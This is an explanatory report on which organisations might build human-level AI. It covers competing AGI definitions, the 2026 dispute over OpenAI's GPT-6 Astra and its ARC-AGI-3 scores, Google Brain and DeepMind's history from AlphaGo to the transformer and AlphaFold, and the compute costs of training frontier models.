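# Who is likeliest to build human-level AI: Google, other industry labs, universities, nonprofits and governments

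## What would count as building human-level AI, and who could do it

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do about the full range of mental work that people can do. Several companies say they want to build one, and universities, nonprofits and governments train AI models too. Many people think the large industry labs will build AGI first because they have the researchers, computers and money. Google has plenty of all three, so it is the natural case for testing that view. Who is likeliest to succeed depends partly on facts about the organisations and partly on how AGI is defined, which people disagree about. In September 2026 two prominent executives announced that AGI had arrived, and several people who study or test these systems replied that nobody had shown that it had.

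The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is older than most of the companies now competing to build it. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). AGI was a fringe interest in those years, and Goertzel recalled to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that people thought you were "a nutcase" for talking about real thinking machines.

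### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The recent argument centres on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as people intend).

In pretraining, the first stage, engineers train a very large neural network to predict the next word in a text. The network is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. After each prediction, the training program compares the result with the word that actually followed and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that predicting the next word well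 requires learning grammar and a good deal about the world.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as a mathematics problem or a programming job, and receives a reward when the result is good. Training then makes whatever earned the reward more likely. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether the code runs, or from a human or AI judge. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explaining that pretraining and reinforcement learning compound, because a model with better pretraining makes fewer mistakes when it starts trying things out and so learns faster.

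Deployment means putting the finished model on servers where people can use it, usually with added instructions, tools and some way of storing notes. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days, but kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A company can also build a model and hold it back, so the first organisation to build human-level AI may not be the first to sell it. OpenAI later abandoned plans to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

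Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a decimal point. The total is the number of chips times the useful operations each performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ in a hundred days (these are not Astra's figures). A rule of thumb for pretraining is that each word or word fragment in the data takes about six operations per parameter, so doubling both the size of the network and the amount of text quadruples the compute.

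OpenAI told reporters that Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips used for most AI training) at a site in Texas. The chip count indicates the scale of the run, but calculating the training compute also requires the speed of the chips and the length of the run.

### Three definitions, three possible winners

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has the advantage of pointing to something measurable. But Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who review nine existing definitions in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), point out that some signs of intelligence have no clear market price, and that a test based on economic value seems to require a company to put a system to work before it counts.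 If law, public opinion or caution delayed its use, a system could exist for years before it counted as AGI. The definition also leaves unclear whether physical work such as plumbing and nursing is included. OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which Morris and colleagues take as a hint that it did not have physical jobs in mind.

The paper *Levels of AGI* rates AI systems by performance and generality. To count as general, a system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "Emerging" AGI does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most of the tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. As of September 2023, the paper placed ChatGPT and Google's Bard at "Emerging" and no system at any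 higher general level. The ratings depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

On this scale OpenAI's definition lands near "Exceptional" (the 99th percentile), while many of the older definitions fit "Competent" (the 50th). The gap is wide enough that one lab could easily reach the lower mark while another reaches the higher. The comparison group also matters. Morris and colleagues compare a system with people who have the skill in question, so its programming is judged against programmers' work. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed in March 2026 to compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Most of those adults cannot program at all, so their median is easy to beat. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which uses AGI to mean roughly median human level, adds that the first AGI will already be superhuman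 at many tasks, since current models are.

The forecasting site Metaculus defines human-level AI by a list of tests, all of which a single system must pass, so that its question can be settled clearly. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, describes the best-known test: a two-hour conversation, with images and audio allowed, in which judges try hard to tell the machine from a person. The other tests include exam questions from many fields, programming problems, and a robotic task, assembling a complicated model car from instructions. Among systems that pass, the one publicly described first wins. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* accepts either a demonstration or a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria. The question's author and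 two AI experts vote on any disputes.

Three different organisations could each meet a different one of these definitions in the same year. Suppose an office-software company releases agents that outperform human staff at most paid work but cannot learn an unfamiliar skill. It would have AGI by OpenAI's charter. A research lab whose in-house system matches the median skilled adult at nearly every mental task, including learning, but goes no higher would have AGI at the "Competent" level. A robotics firm would meet the Metaculus definition with one machine that passes the conversation, exam, programming and model-car tests, even if it is mediocre at much else. The choice of definition would matter a great deal if progress is slow or uneven, but if progress is fast enough, a single system might meet all of them within months, and the choice would hardly matter.

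Others would set the bar lower or higher. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they were general, even if they didn't always perform well. If that is right, several companies built it years ago. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a much harder "Einstein test" of whether a system could arrive at general relativity from the physics that came before it.

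Two of the three main definitions come from organisations that hope to build human-level AI first. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge AGI claims, rates the DeepMind levels highly for clarity but notes that the choice of tests, the certification and any later revision all remain tied to DeepMind. The same worry applies to the definition in OpenAI's charter.

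### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

At Astra's launch on 3 September, Brockman said that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about now, and perhaps to this model. He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though Axios adds that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* quotes a post he wrote a few days later, which said that the AGI era was beginning and that people could date it from Astra, its predecessor or whatever came next. Earlier in the year he had put progress towards AGI at 70 to 80%. These are beliefs about a period, and it is hard to see what evidence would disprove them.

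Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, was blunter, posting "AGI has arrived" on 6 September without saying what he meant by it. When he made a similar claim on Lex Fridman's podcast in March, he used a modest definition, an AI that can create a billion-dollar company. An app that went viral for a while and then died would be enough, and Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero. Nvidia's chips trained Astra, and *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026).

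Much of the excitement came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that passes a model each new screen and sends back its moves. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories so that earlier work stays available.

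Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter, far above its best Standard result. In July, OpenAI had reported a similar effect for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A widely shared comparison after the launch, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, mixed the two harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains this and admits that the site's own launch coverage had mixed them too.

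The 62.7% score is the one to use for comparing companies, because all of them are tested under the same conditions. There is a case for using 99.9% to judge what OpenAI has built. Burnell and colleagues, writing months before Astra, recommended testing a whole system with its built-in tools, but conceded that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when you hand them a calculator.

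Neither number establishes whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize called Astra a step change and found that, with the adapter, it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, but also wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize defines AGI far more broadly, as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

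Marcus took a similar view on launch day. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the system impressive but said that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI, and he expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. After Huang's post, he complained of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, have a list of ten things an AGI should be able to do, and Marcus estimates that Astra can do one or two of them.

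One of the ten items on the list is an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few humans could write. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the items describe something closer to superintelligence, and the objection seems fair. But Forrester's more generous verdict is also hard to check. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, social understanding and awareness of one's own thinking, so nobody can yet compare a system with people across the whole range of abilities.

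### Who could build it

Six kinds of organisation train large AI models or might do so. They differ mainly in who pays and who is in charge.

| Kind of builder | Who pays and who decides | A current example |
|---|---|---|
| Lab inside a large technology firm | The parent company, out of its other business | Google DeepMind |
| Independent AI company | Investors and customers; it rents computers or builds them with partners | OpenAI |
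| University | Grants and public funds; academics choose the research | ETH Zurich, which built the open model Apertus with its sister university EPFL and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre |
| Nonprofit | Donors and grants, under a charitable mission | The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which makes the OLMo models |
| Government project | The state, for public or strategic ends | The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon models |
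| Open collective | Volunteers, with donated computing time | EleutherAI, which began as an online group in 2020 |

The six categories overlap. Universities developed Apertus but trained it on a public supercomputer, EleutherAI has since set up a nonprofit institute, and OpenAI started as a nonprofit. In 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI would belong to a for-profit corporation.

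People discussing who is "winning" at AI often conflate three questions: who has the best model now, who will reach AGI first, and who supplies what the builders need. After Astra's release, Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that OpenAI had the best model for the first time in about a year. His judgement applies to early September 2026, and Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their own leading models around the same time. If the lead can change within a year, having the best model in a given month is only weak evidence about who will reach AGI first, which may be years away.

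A supplier can do very well without building a frontier model. Nvidia took in $96 billion in the quarter it reported in August 2026, and it sells chips to competing labs, so it doesn't need any particular lab to win. Ideas spread even more easily than chips, because researchers publish them and rivals can use them right away. OpenAI's GPT models, for example, use the transformer (the T in GPT), a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

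## What Google's research produced, from Google Brain and DeepMind to their merger in 2023

Google Brain and DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, did much of Google's AI research in the 2010s. Google Brain produced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The two groups' work also included a program that beat one of the world's best Go players and a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Google paid for all of this, but OpenAI, a much smaller organisation, used the transformer to build ChatGPT.

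### Two groups under one owner

Google Brain began in 2011 as a side project of Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, the researcher Greg Corrado, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who worked at Google part-time. They wanted to see what neural networks would do with far more data and computing than academics could usually get. In 2012 the team trained a network on ten million images from YouTube videos, using 16,000 processor cores, and found that one of its artificial neurons had learned to respond to cats, although nobody had labelled any of the images. Google could also use the group's work in its products, because better networks improved speech recognition, search and translation. In 2013 Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need twice as much computing in its data centres, so it designed its own AI chip,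 the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU).

DeepMind had a more ambitious aim and much less money. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 to build AGI. Hassabis started with games, which he had been programming since 1988. That year he wrote a version of Othello that beat his younger brother, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI*. A game gives a learning system a clear score and as many attempts as the available computing power allows. In 2013 DeepMind showed that one learning method could master several Atari games using only the screen pixels and the score.

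DeepMind had raised £2 million early on, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel. Google paid $600 million for the company in January 2014, which gave the early investors a 5,000% return, according to Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019).

Hassabis has said in interviews that he sold DeepMind to get on with the research. Raising money took up a lot of his time, and Larry Page, Google's co-founder, suggested that he could use the company Page had already built instead of spending years building his own. Google also had far more computers than a start-up could buy, and Hassabis expected them to speed up the work. Founders have reasons to describe a lucrative sale in high-minded terms, but DeepMind did need the computing, as its next big project showed.

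The founders tried to keep some control over DeepMind, which stayed in London under its own management. Google agreed to an ethics board and a ban on military uses, though DeepMind later declined to say who sat on the board. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, says in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) that Hassabis was not always attached to the Google deal.

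### AlphaGo

Go is hard for computers because a player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a program can search only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. AlphaGo, which David Silver, Aja Huang and their colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2016, used two neural networks to reduce the search. One selected moves worth considering, and the other evaluated positions without playing them out.

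The team first trained a policy network, which takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. After training on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, it predicted the human's next move correctly 57% of the time. The team then improved a copy of the network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, with a win as the reward, and eventually beat the original network in more than 80% of games.

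The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. The team trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play and paired with that game's result. They had first tried using many positions from the same game, but these were so alike that the network memorised outcomes and did badly on new games.

During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks through Monte Carlo tree search, which built a tree of possible continuations over many passes. Each pass started from the current position and worked down the tree, always taking the move with the highest Q + u. Q was the average result of earlier passes through that move, and u was a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P was the probability from the policy network and N was the number of earlier visits. AlphaGo therefore tried promising moves early, and their bonus shrank with each visit. When a pass reached a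 position at the edge of the tree, the program scored it with the value network, scored it again by playing the game out quickly with a much simpler policy, and averaged the two. It then updated Q for every move on the path. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had visited most.

The search worked better with the policy network trained on human games than with the self-taught copy, even though the copy was the stronger player. The team guessed that this was because people consider a wider variety of good moves.

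In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go professionals, 4–1 in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game startled the commentators, and Silver said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected move, after which AlphaGo played badly.

AlphaGo is good evidence that being inside a large company helps. The version that beat Lee Sedol ran on 48 TPUs, chips that nobody outside Google could get at the time, and two of the AlphaGo paper's twenty authors worked for Google in California. Academics had invented Monte Carlo tree search a decade earlier, but few universities could have paid for self-play on this scale. AlphaGo is much weaker evidence about who will build AGI, because it could only play Go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner and allows unlimited practice. Most human work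 has none of these features.

### The transformer

Before 2017, researchers usually processed language with recurrent networks, which read a passage one word at a time and carry a summary forward. By the end of a long passage, the summary has often lost details from the beginning. Researchers at the University of Montreal improved these networks in 2014 by adding attention, which let them look back at particular earlier words. Around the same time, Jakob Uszkoreit, at Google, began to think that attention might work without the recurrent network. Few people agreed, and even his father, a well-known computational linguist, had doubts. Uszkoreit and some colleagues got good results on short texts in 2016, but his collaborators then turned to using the method in Google's products.

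The team that completed the new design came together largely by chance. Uszkoreit won over Illia Polosukhin at lunch in a Google café, when Polosukhin was struggling with a question-answering system, and Ashish Vaswani joined from Google Brain. Noam Shazeer, who had been at Google since 2000 and was frustrated with existing language methods, overheard colleagues discussing the idea and offered to help, according to a Financial Times article that Today in the Markets reposted. The design had performed only about as well as the best recurrent networks until Shazeer wrote his own version of the code, which outperformed them.

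The eight authors called their paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Its central formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The network turns each word into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are tables that hold these lists, with one row for each word. Suppose the network is processing "it" in the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big". It multiplies the query for "it" by the key for each word, number by number, and adds up the results to get that word's score. A high score means the word is relevant to "it", so a well-trained network should give "trophy" a high score. QKᵀ is the table of these scores for every pair of words.

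The network then divides the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of each key. In the original transformer dₖ was 64, so the network divided by 8. Long lists tend to produce large scores, and without the division nearly all the weight would go to a single word, which makes training difficult. Next, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for "it" is the weighted average of all the value lists, so it contains a lot of information from "trophy" and a little from every other word. The transformer runs several of these operations side by side and stacks many layers of them. It also adds a signal for each word's position, because the formula ignores word order.

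A recurrent network can't start on the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth. Attention can process all the words at once, because it computes the scores for all pairs of words in one large matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very well. During training, the whole text is already available, so a language model can learn to predict every word in it at once, as long as a mask hides the later words from each prediction. The finished model still has to write one word at a time. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the number of scores.

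"Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer on translation. The larger of its two models beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, a scale that compares a machine's output with human translations. Training it took three and a half days on eight GPUs, about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations in all. Many university departments could have managed that, so Google's computing power doesn't explain why the transformer came from Google. A better explanation is that Google employed many good researchers near each other and let them spend months on an idea their bosses hadn't asked for. Niki Parmar, a co-author, has credited the company for this.

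### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. DeepMind began working on the problem in 2016, after the match in Seoul, and put John Jumper in charge of the team about six months after he finished his doctorate, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*.

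AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence of amino acids as input. It first searches databases for similar proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. Two positions that tend to change together during evolution are probably close to each other in the folded protein. A network built largely from attention layers then refines two tables, using each to update the other. One table holds the related sequences, and the other has an entry for each pair of amino acids in the target protein. A second network turns the result into three-dimensional positions for the atoms. The system feeds its answer back in several times to improve it, and gives a confidence score for each amino acid in the final structure.

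AlphaFold 2 competed in CASP14, the 2020 round of a competition that academics have run every two years since 1994. Teams predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences, using proteins whose shapes laboratories have found but not yet published. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close to the right place. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest category of proteins. Its typical backbone error was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

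The final model trained in about eleven days on 128 TPU cores, a modest amount of computing for a company like Google. Keeping a large team on the problem for four years with nothing to sell cost more. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019 alone, the year before CASP14, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. An independent company or a university group would have struggled to find investors or grants to fund such an effort.

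Google could also afford to fund projects that led to nothing. DeepMind worked on hospital software and on AI that played StarCraft, and people familiar with its plans later told reporters that it had spent years on a financial trading project before dropping it. Judging the research only by AlphaGo and AlphaFold makes it seem more reliably productive than it was.

AlphaFold 2 also depended heavily on public science. It learned mostly from the Protein Data Bank, an open archive where biologists had deposited about 170,000 structures over half a century. Once DeepMind had shown that the problem could be solved, others quickly followed. By July 2021, David Baker's group at the University of Washington had published a system that came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

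### From the transformer to ChatGPT

Google published the transformer in June 2017 and filed patents on it, mainly to protect itself from lawsuits. Soon after the transformer paper came out, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, suggested that his colleague Alec Radford try the new design. Sutskever had worked at Google Brain and co-written the AlphaGo paper.

Alec Radford and his colleagues at OpenAI used the transformer to build the first GPT model in 2018, with 117 million parameters. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion and was trained on 300 billion word fragments. By the rule of six operations per parameter per fragment, its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, around 14,000 times as many as the larger model in "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. ChatGPT also relied on a method of training models on human preferences, which researchers at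 OpenAI and DeepMind published together in 2017. Google or its subsidiary DeepMind therefore helped develop both of the main ideas behind ChatGPT, while OpenAI combined them, paid for the large-scale training and released the product.

Shazeer, at least, seems to have realised what the transformer meant, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he doubts that anyone at Google did. Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the transformer paper, remembers Shazeer proposing to executives at about the time of publication that Google should drop its entire search index and train a huge transformer instead. Even Kaiser thought this was ridiculous. In 2018 Google researchers released BERT, a transformer that helps computers interpret text, and the company began using it in search the next year. Uszkoreit, who was in a good position to judge, thinks Google could have had a model as good as GPT-3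 in 2019 or 2020, though nobody can check this.

Google also had a chatbot, Meena, which Shazeer had helped to build. When its researchers described Meena in January 2020, they said they were not releasing a public demonstration because of difficulties with safety and bias. Shazeer left in 2021 after the company decided not to release a chatbot he had developed, according to Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer*.

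The people involved give several reasons for the delay. At a staff meeting in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Dean said that Google had to be more conservative than a small start-up because of the risk to its reputation, CNBC reported. Chatbots often state falsehoods confidently, and people expect Google's answers to be right. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, said in 2023 that it wasn't clear to him that going first would have worked out as well, and that Google could do more once people had seen how the technology worked. This sounds like a justification after the fact, but it may be true. Parmar similarly said that Google had much more at stake than OpenAI. Search advertising brought in more than half of the company's revenue in 2022, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on adverts.

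Former staff also blame management. In a Bloomberg Opinion column that Advisor Perspectives (2023) republished, several former scientists and engineers recalled having to get ideas approved by many layers of managers. An outside firm that searched LinkedIn profiles for the column estimated that Google had 7,133 people working on AI, while OpenAI had about 150 AI researchers. Aidan Gomez, who worked on the transformer as an intern, complained that Google wasn't adopting the technology.

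These explanations have different implications for Google's chances of building AGI. Worries about reputation and advertising fade once a rival has gone first, because holding back then becomes the bigger risk, but slow management is harder to fix. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, which was possible because it already had a language model to run it on. That speed gives some support to the view that worries about reputation and advertising had held Google back. Still, Google needed pressure from a competitor to release a chatbot, even though it had invented the method and had the money, the chips and a working chatbot.

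By then most of the researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google. Polosukhin left early in 2017, before the paper appeared, and founded Near, which became a blockchain company. Gomez co-founded Cohere, which makes language models for businesses, in 2019. In 2021 Vaswani and Parmar left to start Adept and later Essential AI. That same year Uszkoreit founded Inceptive, a biotech company, Kaiser joined OpenAI, and Shazeer co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Llion Jones, the last to leave, went in 2023 and helped start Sakana AI in Tokyo. Most of these companies were built around transformers, so Google had in effect trained the founders of several competitors. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a licensing deal with Character.AI that brought Shazeer and some of his team back to work on its Gemini models.

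### The merger

DeepMind's managers had been trying for years to get more independence from Google. They wanted a separate legal structure for research they considered sensitive, and the founders suggested one that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The outcome is not very surprising, since DeepMind relied on Alphabet for money and computers, and Alphabet had little reason to keep paying for a laboratory it no longer controlled.

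On 20 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, Pichai announced that DeepMind and Google Brain would merge into Google DeepMind, led by Hassabis. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as the latest step to keep Google from falling behind. In a note to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published, Hassabis wrote that the work needed "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and simpler decisions, and that the new unit would bring the researchers together with the computing power they needed.

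Two groups had made sense while experiments were cheap, because each could follow its own interests and one might take up an idea the other ignored. But by 2022 both were training very large language models. Brain had PaLM and LaMDA, the model behind Bard, while DeepMind had Gopher and Chinchilla, which it used to work out how to divide computing between network size and the amount of text. Google had to split its chips and engineers between the two programmes, while OpenAI was putting nearly all of its own into one. Dean became chief scientist of the new unit, and its first big joint project was a series of models that could handle images and sound as well as text, according to The Next Web. Google later named them Gemini.

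Hassabis still spoke well of the merger in April 2026, saying that it had joined Brain's computing resources to DeepMind's research culture and that the lab had gone back to working like a start-up, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). Some former employees complain that Google's researchers have to navigate internal politics to get computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator*. If they are right, Google's total computing power overstates what any one of its research teams can use.

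In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and Dean announced that he was leaving to start a company with Google as an investor, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Google said that Hassabis would concentrate on science and long-term strategy. Three anonymous DeepMind engineers interviewed for Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) saw the change as another step in the lab's absorption into the rest of Google, with power moving from London to California.

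The leading figures behind all three famous results have also left. Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In June 2026 Shazeer left Google for a second time, less than two years after his expensive return, to lead OpenAI's research on model design. Within days, Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, announced that he was going to Anthropic. He had already moved off protein research and spent his last months at Google on AI coding tools, where the company was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Google still has the chips, the data and thousands of other researchers, but its record from 2016 to 2020 is now a weaker guide to what it will do next.

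## Compute and money: what a frontier model costs and who can pay

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips, data and money going into AI, estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That is more than 1,600 times as many as GPT-3 needed in 2020. Only a handful of organisations can pay for a training run of this size. Google owns more of the necessary chips than any other company, but it rents many of them to competitors, and its own AI lab probably had slightly fewer to work with than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

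### How much compute a model needs

As a formula, the rule of thumb for pretraining compute is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the training text. To make a prediction, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so N counts only those in use. Reinforcement learning adds to this total, and it can take a lot of computation because the model has to generate many long attempts to learn from.

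A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large network on a little text or a smaller one on a lot. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised using most of any extra compute to enlarge the network. They suggested that a lab with ten times the compute should make its network about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text.

DeepMind tested this advice and found that it was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. One of their methods was to fit this formula to the results:

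L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because people's writing is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks with more training text. The team estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. In the formula, its size term is about 0.05 and its text term about 0.25, so most of its avoidable loss came from too little text. The team then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters but 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Its terms are about 0.08 and 0.16, which lowers the total from about 0.30 to 0.24. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven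 points above Gopher.

Because α and β are similar, a lab should increase N and D at about the same rate. With four times the compute, it should double both, keeping roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI later found that the published constants didn't fit the data well. Their corrected values for α and β, 0.35 and 0.37, are even closer together and support the same advice.

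DeepMind published the result, so every other lab could use it. The 20-to-1 ratio gives the best model for a given training budget, but it doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with hundreds of millions of users has good reason to train a smaller network on far more text than Chinchilla's ratio suggests, because each answer will then cost less.

### What one run costs

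Suppose a lab wants to repeat Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations using Nvidia H100 chips, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40% of the chip's advertised speed for the arithmetic usually used in training, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The run would need 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 350 million chip-hours. That would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips, or about 400 years on 100 chips.

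OpenAI's spending gives a rough price for a chip-hour. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. During 2025 OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100s to about 1.7 million. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, the average was about 900,000, and OpenAI paid a little over $2 per chip-hour.

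Anthropic seems to pay somewhat less. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that it began the year with the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. If that is right, Anthropic paid at most about $1.70 per chip-hour. Both rates depend on uncertain estimates of how many chips the companies had, but they are close enough to be useful. At $2, the 350 million chip-hours would cost about $700 million.

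A developer also needs a data center with enough power to run the chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, estimates that the largest training runs in its data, such as Grok 3's, drew more than 100 million watts.

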